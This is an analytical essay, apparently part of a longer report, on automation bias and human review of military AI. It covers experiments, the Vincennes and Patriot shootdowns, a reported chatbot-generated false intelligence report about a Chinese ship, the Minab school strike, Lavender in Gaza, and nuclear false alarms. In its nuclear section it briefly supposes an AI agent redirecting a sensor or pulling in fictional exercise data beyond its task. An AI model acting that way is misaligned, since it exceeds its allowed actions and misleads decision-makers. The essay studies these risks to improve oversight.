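The comparison group came from an experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and scored each person's AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. After advice from an AI, people with the lowest scores switched their answers 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

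But the advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50 per cent for those who knew least about AI to nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most.

The West Point results only partly support the curve. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and followed bad advice less often, as Horowitz and Kahn would predict. But knowledge of AI made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for who was a cadet, although they tested for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curve. The second study is also not a fully independent test of the first, because its 702 members of the public came from the original 9,000.

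### Time, workload, wording and rank

People in the nine-country experiment relied on the AI more when the task was harder, switching their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. The harder rounds combined a shorter time limit with a more heavily obscured aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. More self-confident people relied on the AI less. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent after AI advice for those who got none right.

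A heavy workload can lead reviewers to check by rote. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, describes a radiation therapy machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

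Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, describes a similar effect on teams in an article for the Modern War Institute. In NASA experiments, some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding. A headquarters that relies on several officers to catch an error could lose that protection if they stop discussing the case.

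Confident wording had a small effect in the nine-country sample, where describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 points. The cadets responded more strongly, switching in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues treat this as good calibration, since an officer should give more weight to a tested system. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label did not indicate accuracy. Responding to such labels helps officers only if the labels are true, and a large language model can sound just as confident when it is wrong.

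Rank is the least studied of these influences. Hay argues that commanders have a career incentive to defer to software, because they may look reckless if they trust their own judgement and get it wrong, but can say they used the best tool available if they followed the AI. This is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. Senior officers might instead be more averse to advice, if long experience has made them sure of themselves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin list mid-career and late-career officers among the groups that researchers should test next.

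Horowitz and Kahn cite research on aversion to algorithms. People became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, and one failure made them distrust even a highly reliable system.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their movements to the crew.

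The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that a crew member on the USS Vincennes picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The signal plausibly came from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the operator had first set the equipment's range on the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the identification.

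Another crew member then began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his screen would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence did not check his own screen before passing these reports to the captain, who by then had less than a minute to decide.

General George Crist, head of US Central Command, accepted a Navy medical team's explanation that cited stress, fatigue and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way rejects information that does not fit. He thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and he censured the air defense officer for failing to check it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude report had settled the matter. He held Iran chiefly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle and recommended withdrawing the censure,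 and the defense secretary agreed. Crowe also wanted better displays, because the ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time and the captain would have had to look elsewhere for it.

Researchers now often cite the case as an example of people overruling a correct machine. The official record contradicts the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET brief, and the West Point paper repeats. Crowe wrote that the sensor data were accurate but that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The crew misread the data on speed and bearing as well as altitude, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. They trusted one another's reports over their screens, but Aegis did not advise them that the aircraft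 was civilian.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three people. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the manufacturer described Patriot as having automated operations that a human could override.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to the CSET brief, it found a series of human and machine failures and faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default, so the system would fire unless somebody stopped it, and critics said that crews trained by rote, with little practice in judgement. In some of the incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic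 mode and could not fire by itself, and an operator approved firing on a misidentified aircraft.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for 35 years, concluded that a system like Patriot with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Breaking Defense (2017) quotes him on a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full automation, where people and machines are inherently hard to fit together.

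### How much ten reviewers can catch

In a hypothetical headquarters, a system makes 1,000 recommendations in a day, and 100 of them are wrong. Ten reviewers are on duty at all hours, so each desk handles 100 recommendations a day and has 24 × 60 / 100 = 14.4 minutes for each. (This would take about thirty people on eight-hour shifts. Ten people working one shift each would have less than five minutes per recommendation.)

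If the reviewers catch half of the 100 errors and reject none of the 900 correct recommendations, they still approve 50 mistakes a day. About 5 per cent of the 950 recommendations they approve are then wrong, an improvement on the 10 per cent before review. The 50 per cent catch rate is a guess, and neither experiment measured it for reviewers in a headquarters.

Fourteen minutes is enough for a useful check only if the reviewer has a source the software didn't use. Suppose the software recommends a strike on a clinic because its database still lists the building as an ammunition warehouse. Even a careful reviewer with an hour to spare would approve the strike if they checked only that database, because they would find the same entry.

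Let *q* be the share of errors that come from faulty data the reviewer also relies on, and *d* the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches. If nobody catches an error that comes from the shared data, then

catch rate = (1 − *q*) × *d*.

The table shows how many of the 100 errors pass.

| Share of errors from shared faulty data (*q*) | Errors that pass if reviewers catch half of the others | Errors that pass if reviewers catch all of the others |
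|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 50% | 75 | 50 |
| 80% | 90 | 80 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

As *q* approaches 100 per cent, the catch rate falls to zero however diligent the reviewers are. Real reviewers would do slightly better, because some would notice that an entry is old or makes no sense. But when most errors come from shared data, an independent source helps more than extra time. In June 1980 the duty officers had an independent source in NORAD, which saw no sign of a launch. On the Vincennes, the air defence officer and the captain had accurate data available, but both relied on the same false reports, so the second person added no real check.

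Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt the Pentagon's presumption that whoever approves a strike is exercising judgement, and the arithmetic supports them. A reviewer's approval is good evidence of judgement if the reviewer has separate information and time to use it, but very weak evidence if the reviewer has only the machine's sources.

More accurate software can also make human review less effective. In a 2016 review that the West Point paper cites, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy, presumably because they stopped expecting mistakes. The more accurate software can still be the better choice. If it made 10 errors a day and reviewers caught a fifth of them, 8 would get through, compared with 50 if it made 100 and reviewers caught half. But a commander should not count on reviewers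 who catch only a fifth of errors to stop a rare catastrophic one.

### Losing the skill to check

Some analysts expect reviewers to get worse at catching mistakes the longer they use such systems. Reviewers maintain their skill through practice, and the software handles the routine cases that would provide most of that practice. They still have to take over when the software fails, often in an unusual case and under pressure. Newcomers may never learn to do the work unaided.

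Aviation offers a partial precedent. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 lost reliable speed readings and its autopilot switched off. The pilots stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall. The CSET brief by Kahn and colleagues reports concern after the crash that automation was eroding pilots' skills by leaving them few chances to fly in difficult conditions. But a flurry of confusing alerts also contributed, so the crash is not clear evidence of lost skill.

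Hay applies the argument to soldiers, citing preliminary studies in education and cognitive science in which people who relied heavily on AI put less effort into solving problems. He fears that the Army will train leaders who act quickly but cannot adapt when the software fails or an enemy deceives it. But putting less effort into a task does not necessarily mean a lasting loss of ability, and Hay says that lessons from civilian studies may not carry over to the battlefield. A direct test would measure how well analysts assess cases without software before and after a year of using it, and compare them with a group that never had it.

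In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kahn (2025) agrees that people can hand over too much judgement, but she thinks that handing over some of it is the point of the technology. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer is more reliable. Losing a skill matters less when a machine is demonstrably better at the task. Engineers can show this for catapult launches by repeating them, but they have no comparable way to show it for assessments of an enemy's intentions.

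### What training, design and rules can do

Kahn replies to the critics that armed forces have more control over how people use a system than almost any civilian organisation does. They can decide who qualifies to use it, how often users must retrain, and when an operator must look for a second source. The CSET brief she co-wrote recommends qualification standards for users, consistent interface design, and regular reviews of the rules as the technology changes.

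The cadets did much better than the public, which suggests that training helps, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of their training, and nobody retested them months later or under combat stress. By the study's rough measure, they also ignored good advice about as often as the public did, so a course that makes officers warier of bad recommendations may not help them accept good ones.

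Interface design is somewhat better supported by evidence, though mostly from outside the armed forces. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which the West Point paper cites, found that the most effective designs make people evaluate an output critically and verify it themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Adding a paragraph of reasons to a target recommendation could therefore make the human review worse.

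Warnings may do little if people can ignore them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more alerts to its driver-assistance software. US regulators opened a new investigation the following April, and according to the CSET brief later that year, the effect of the changes was still unclear.

Institutional rules can shift the balance between trusting a machine and trusting people. The Army and Navy had air defence systems with very similar automatic functions, but Army doctrine made Patriot's automatic mode the default, while Navy doctrine favoured human decisions. Both services still had disasters. These cases don't show which policy causes fewer deaths, because the brief doesn't give the number of correct engagements and avoided mistakes under each.

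Hay wants the Army to run its own experiments at its combat training centres, testing different ways of presenting the AI's output to tired soldiers working under pressure. Trainers could also plant recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the officers approve.

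## What went wrong when AI-assisted assessments were used in recent wars?

Critics of military AI can point to three recent cases: a false report about a Chinese ship, a strike on an Iranian school, and Israel's targeting in Gaza. Neither the US nor the Israeli government has published a full account of any of them. Most of the details come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The Chinese ship

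In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but stopped when officials found that the report was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

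An analyst at Special Operations Command wrote the report using information about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo) from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The analyst put the information into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) points out that decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable.

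Outlets that summarised CNN's story disagree about where the chatbot's mix of open sources and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) came from. Most say the chatbot combined them itself, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied the mix. If the chatbot chose the sources, the analyst may not have known what its conclusion was based on.

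Some parts of the story are better supported than others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* says four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. The much-quoted line that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official described the government's tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", and so thought the distinction hardly mattered.

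The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. An official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, and that it is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

The error passed at least five points where somebody could have stopped it.

| Step | What reportedly happened | A check that might have exposed the error |
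|---|---|---|
| Reading the manifest | A chatbot identified the cargo | A specialist in such materials reads the manifest |
| Drawing the conclusion | The chatbot combined open and secret sources | The analyst traces the conclusion back to particular documents |
| Writing the report | AI put the finding into the standard format | The analyst states in the report that a chatbot identified the cargo |
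| Sending it out | The report circulated across the military | A second analyst compares it with the original sources |
| Planning the interception | Forces got ready to board | Planners ask to see the evidence before anyone takes off |

The right-hand column is inference. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that no information is available on which checks the military applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation, so some of these checks may have taken place and failed. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

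The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. Anyone who sees an answer in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot and can discount it. Once the same answer was in the standard format, readers apparently had no sign of its source. Officials learned that a chatbot was involved only when they examined the report closely.

The claim was also unlikely from the start. Suppose that one cargo ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and that a chatbot flags 90 per cent of those ships and one in 1,000 of the rest. By the same formula as for the flagged combatants, only about 8 per cent of its flags would be correct. (The odds would be better if analysts already had good reason to suspect this particular ship.)

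More experienced analysts caught the mistake by going back to the underlying information, according to the Indian Express. But they did so very late, and no rule seems to have guaranteed that they would. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single standard for checking AI output. One of CNN's sources also said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

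Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and the strike on the Iranian school. Their letter, as quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, cites "public reports" for both, so it does not independently confirm either.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US investigators soon thought American forces were probably responsible. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

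Published death tolls for the Minab school strike range from about 150 to nearly 200. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gives 168, a figure from UN and Iranian officials in the first weeks. The often-cited figure of 120 is an estimate of the number of children killed.

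The mistake began years before the strike. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images going back almost a decade showed new walls, a separate entrance and a playground. An analyst noticed and recorded some of these changes in 2019, but the analyst's tool was not linked to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. This account comes from The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which summarises what officials told Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

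The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites Los Angeles Times reporting that the target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on staff typing in changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but no one updated its entry.

Several later checks could have caught the error. Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But a reviewer who does not compare new images with old ones has little reason to doubt the record. Commanders can also order a separate check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it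 is not clear whether anyone ordered one.

CNN's account is more damaging to the commanders. According to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), CNN found that the strike went ahead after they ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If this is right, better links between databases would not have been enough, because someone had already warned them.

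### How much of Minab was the software's doing?

Albergotti's sources blamed people for the disaster. They said the compound was a fixed target from a list the military had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. They thought software might well have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

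Later reports give the software a larger role. In September, Bloomberg's sources listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes, along with the old data and a compressed timetable. Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Arab News, Washington has not said whether AI played any part in the Minab strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI tools to process data, but said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

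These accounts are compatible. People could have listed the compound years ago, and Maven could then have taken the entry from the database and recommended it for the opening attack. In that case, the software relied on an old human assessment without reassessing the site. Nothing in the reporting shows that a machine decided to strike the school.

The pace of the attack is harder to judge. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but people could spend longer than that on each one because many worked in parallel and had prepared fixed targets in advance. If a thorough check of one site takes an analyst two hours, a thousand sites would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts, which a large command could manage in a few weeks. Speed is a weak excuse for fixed targets, since Washington chose the day of the attack, but a better one for targets that appeared after the fighting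 started.

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime, according to War on the Rocks (2026). A criminal court would need stronger proof, and the finding does not establish what the software did. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 23 October.

The US military has changed its procedures, partly by using more AI. *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a 72news.ru article relaying Bloomberg, reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, made dozens of adjustments to Maven and added public data on where civilians are. AI will also check additional data to establish what a building is for. Keating (2026) describes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* how Palantir upgraded the system to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

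Checking targets against a map or a business listing is a sensible response to what went wrong, because the reviewers shared the database's error and the check would have given them an independent source. But it does little to protect a school that nobody has listed, and an enemy can invent a listing to protect a barracks. Some defence officials privately warn that another mistake like the one at Minab is still quite likely.

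### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Critics accuse Israeli commanders of accepting errors they knew about when using AI in Gaza. Israeli forces have reportedly used several AI systems to generate targets and plan strikes, including Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Most of the claims about Lavender come from the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. According to Keating's summary of these claims, personnel early in the war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. War on the Rocks cites reports that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target. Arab News reports that such systems helped analysts go from generating about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day.

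The three figures may well describe different systems and periods. If they all applied to the same system, one officer could approve a day's list of 100 targets in 33 minutes. Ten of those targets would be wrong, and in five days the wrong targets alone would equal the old yearly total. It also matters what the 10 per cent is a share of. If it means that nine in ten of the people flagged were militants, Lavender did far better than the hypothetical classifier described earlier, for which the share was about 27 per cent. Any such figure also depends on whom the army counts as a militant.

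The Israeli military disputes this description of Lavender. In a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, it called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said it did not use AI to identify militants. Israel also denies a broader accusation, made by Amnesty International and a UN commission, that it knowingly caused thousands of civilian deaths, in part through its reported use of Lavender. The two sides disagree about both what the software does and how accurate it is, and outsiders cannot settle this without the system's records.

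If +972's sources are right, the army knew that one target in ten was wrong and still allowed only 20 seconds for review. Better reviewers would not have solved the problem, because commanders would already have decided how many mistakes to accept. The software would have made that policy possible on a large scale.

### A drone with no one to approve the strike

In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to War on the Rocks, in reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. This incident involved delegated action, so it offers little evidence about assessment for a commander. In the other cases, the objection is that people approved strikes or prepared operations based on bad information, whereas here, by this account, nobody had the chance to approve or refuse the strike.

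### An AI failure, the wrong tool, or bad intelligence work?

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, sees the ship report as a familiar kind of bad intelligence work that AI has made easier. A former Air Force intelligence officer, she told Keating that there were always officers who did not ask where their data came from or brief colleagues on the uncertainty. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see where the data came from.

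Others think the analyst used the wrong tool. A chatbot can give a fluent answer about a cargo even if the manifest doesn't support it. According to The Moderate Voice's *A False AI Report Nearly Started a War With China*, CNN discussed the case with Cal Newport, a computer scientist, and Josh Rogin, a journalist, and one of them worried that officials had misunderstood what such tools could do.

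The senators put more of the blame on the technology and on the Pentagon's hurry to adopt it. They wrote of "potential AI-hallucination", the usual term for an answer that a model has made up, and wanted standards strict enough to keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report. No agency could meet such standards, just as none has ever kept out human errors.

The news summaries differ over whether the analyst or the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst did, while most others say it was the chatbot.

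Keating calls the ship report an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer, but not the officers who prepared to board. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Training them to be warier of machines would not have helped, because nobody had told them a machine was involved.

Without the software, the error in the ship case would probably not have occurred, although a careless analyst might have made another. At Minab, the old entry would still have been in the database, and a smaller opening attack might or might not have spared the school. In Gaza, if the reported figures are roughly right, there would have been far fewer targets and so fewer mistaken ones, even if analysts working by hand were wrong just as often. By this test, the case for an AI failure is strongest for the ship and weakest for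 Minab, while in Gaza the software mainly increased the number of targets.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sees a larger problem than accuracy. He says leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, yet Iran was still striking American forces in the region nearly nine months after it began. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. Feldstein's complaint resembles Denzel's about campaign plans, since a commander cannot learn from a better list of targets whether hitting them will win the war.

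### The missing successes

These cases cannot show how often AI-assisted assessments go wrong, because armed forces rarely publish the ones that go right. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley said that faster intelligence work with AI was letting special operations troops carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports his claim but gives no example that outsiders could check. Bradley leads Special Operations Command, whose analyst reportedly wrote the false report about the ship. He may be right, and he has good reasons to keep the details secret, but his claim is as hard to test as the anonymous claims against AI.

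Failures are hard to count because the public usually hears of one only if people die or somebody leaks it. If software overlooks a missile launcher or wrongly dismisses a warning, the mistake may never be discovered.

The total number of uses is just as uncertain. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI service, within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a dangerous error, there would have been tens of them. But most of the prompts were probably routine office work, and the true error rate could be much higher or lower.

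The inspectors general could find out more. The senators asked that they get unrestricted access to the two American incidents and any others not yet public. With that access, they could also count the errors in a sample of ordinary intelligence reports, comparing those written with AI to those written without it.

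## Why does AI in nuclear warning and advice worry analysts if no machine can launch?

Shanahan thinks governments can fairly easily rule out giving a machine authority to launch, because everyone understands the danger. He worries more about AI that changes what a leader believes about an enemy before a decision comes up. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship in 2026 did not know that a chatbot had identified its cargo, and Shanahan had warned the previous September that a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons could be in the same position.

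*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes an extreme case in which software does everything from reading satellite and radar data to producing a confident recommendation, and the president then says yes or no. A human is still in the loop, but the president knows nothing about the supposed attack except the software's conclusions.

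### How AI could influence a president unnoticed

One of the four main dangers Shanahan sees is that errors will spread from system to system. Suppose one model sorts radar tracks, a second uses the sorted tracks to estimate the size of an attack, and a third uses the estimate to rank possible responses. If the first model mistakes falling debris for warheads, the estimate and the ranking will be wrong too, even if the other two models work perfectly. A general who sees all the outputs agree may take this as confirmation and tell the president so. Shanahan adds that interacting models may produce results nobody programmed or expected, and that an enemy could start such a chain of errors deliberately, for instance with a faked recording of a political leader.

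AI outside the nuclear system could have a similar effect. A model that finds vehicles in satellite images for conventional targeting might mistakenly detect an enemy's mobile missile launchers outside their bases. Analysts would include the supposed movement in a daily intelligence summary, and a president who had read it would be more inclined to believe a missile warning that night. Searching the nuclear warning computers for AI would not reveal this problem, because the model runs elsewhere.

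Shanahan thinks people underestimate the risk from large language models because they seem remote from nuclear weapons. An analyst might ask a model to shorten a report, and the model might leave out the word "possibly". If another office then quotes the shorter version, nuclear planners will read a tentative claim as an ordinary finding. Shanahan considered the models of 2025 too unreliable for intelligence work that supports nuclear decisions. Newer models may be better, but he points out that they have very little to learn from, since countries have used nuclear weapons only twice in war and seriously considered using them in only a few crises. He wants officials to disclose any use of such models in this work.

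AI agents could change the evidence as well as describe it. An agent told to fill a gap in a threat assessment might redirect a sensor, or take data from an exercise file without recognising that they were fictional. The president would see only the finished assessment. Shanahan expects that specifying everything an agent must not do will be much harder than giving it a task.

Shanahan does not claim that AI has already affected a nuclear decision in any of these ways, and he is just as wary of officers who dismiss machines and trust their instincts. He accepts that some of the effects may differ little from what happened before AI. Human staffs lose caveats too, and no president could trace every sentence in a briefing to its source. But AI can make agreement misleading, because ten analysts in different agencies who use the same model may all repeat one mistake.

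### The false alarms

Analysts' real examples of nuclear warnings going wrong come mostly from the Cold War. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland picked up what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD received the warning with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States unlikely.

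The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. NORAD's screens showed a full-scale attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and the title of Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) is hardly an exaggeration. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test, and its output somehow got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which was a distortion according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. After six minutes, satellite data had still not confirmed any launch, and leaders decided against retaliation, according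 to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

Engineers blamed the alerts of June 1980 on a 46-cent chip in a computer that regularly sent messages reporting 000 missiles. The computer sometimes replaced a 0 with a 2. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, came within a minute of waking the president during one of these alarms. His military assistant had woken him at three in the morning to say that about 250 missiles were on their way, then called back to say 2,200. In a third call, Brzezinski learned that other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates tells the story in his memoirs and blames exercise tapes, which would place it in November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later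 date fits the figure of 2,200 better, since the June fault turned 0s into 2s.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. The political scientist Nathan Orlando argues that if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, according to a Russian-language summary of his article by the news outlet RTVI. No one can be that sure, because only a few political leaders could authorise a Soviet launch, and they might have waited for radar to confirm the attack.

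A similar alarm followed in January 1995, when Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile launched from a submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews.

### The Soviet attempt to calculate the risk of attack

In the Soviet intelligence operation RYaN (a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack"), KGB officers abroad looked for signs from 1981 that the West was preparing a surprise attack. They had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The reports alarmed headquarters, which demanded more, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain.

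In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer analyse East German records of the operation. In 1983, officers in London received an instruction to check how much blood was in the blood banks. A later catalogue listed 292 indicators, some of which involved watching the White House car park. A list that long will always produce warnings. If each indicator looked suspicious in one ordinary month out of twenty, about 15 would look suspicious in an average month.

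The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. American intelligence later learned that it contained about 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. The model set American power at 100, and by 1984 it put Soviet power at 45. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received the results monthly, but no evidence has emerged that it based military plans on them.

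The model seems to have put into numbers a fear its makers already had. The CIA (1997) found that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced both the operation and Moscow's wider view of the threat, and that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting the information. Like the Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam, the model turned officials' judgements into a score that could look more objective than those judgements were.

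In August 1984 a senior KGB officer, Lev Shapkin, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that the indicators needed revision and could mislead them. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether a development was really a crisis. Jones, in his part of the analysis, finds the full catalogue more rational than its reputation. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war in 1983. But the KGB was still producing monthly reports in April 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved.

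### Did people save the day?

Harold Brown warned Carter to expect another false alert, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. Orlando draws much the same lesson from Thule and Petrov and thinks human doubt and fear help keep deterrence stable.

The history only partly supports these analysts. In 1995 people caused the false alarm by failing to pass on a letter, and people chose the assumptions behind RYaN. Officers also had help from other machines. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms, and in three of them the decision not to respond came when satellites showed no sign of an attack. The officers compared one machine with another and believed the right one. Petrov had a harder task because the satellites were the source of the error.

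These cases are also a biased sample, since nobody could study an alarm that ended in nuclear war in the same way. Even without that bias, five good outcomes would prove little. If officers had a 20 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake at each alarm, they would still avoid one in all five about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

Every alarm in the sample was false, so a rule of ignoring all warnings would have been right each time, though useless in a real attack. The cases therefore offer no evidence on whether officers would recognise a real attack, which is part of a warning system's purpose.

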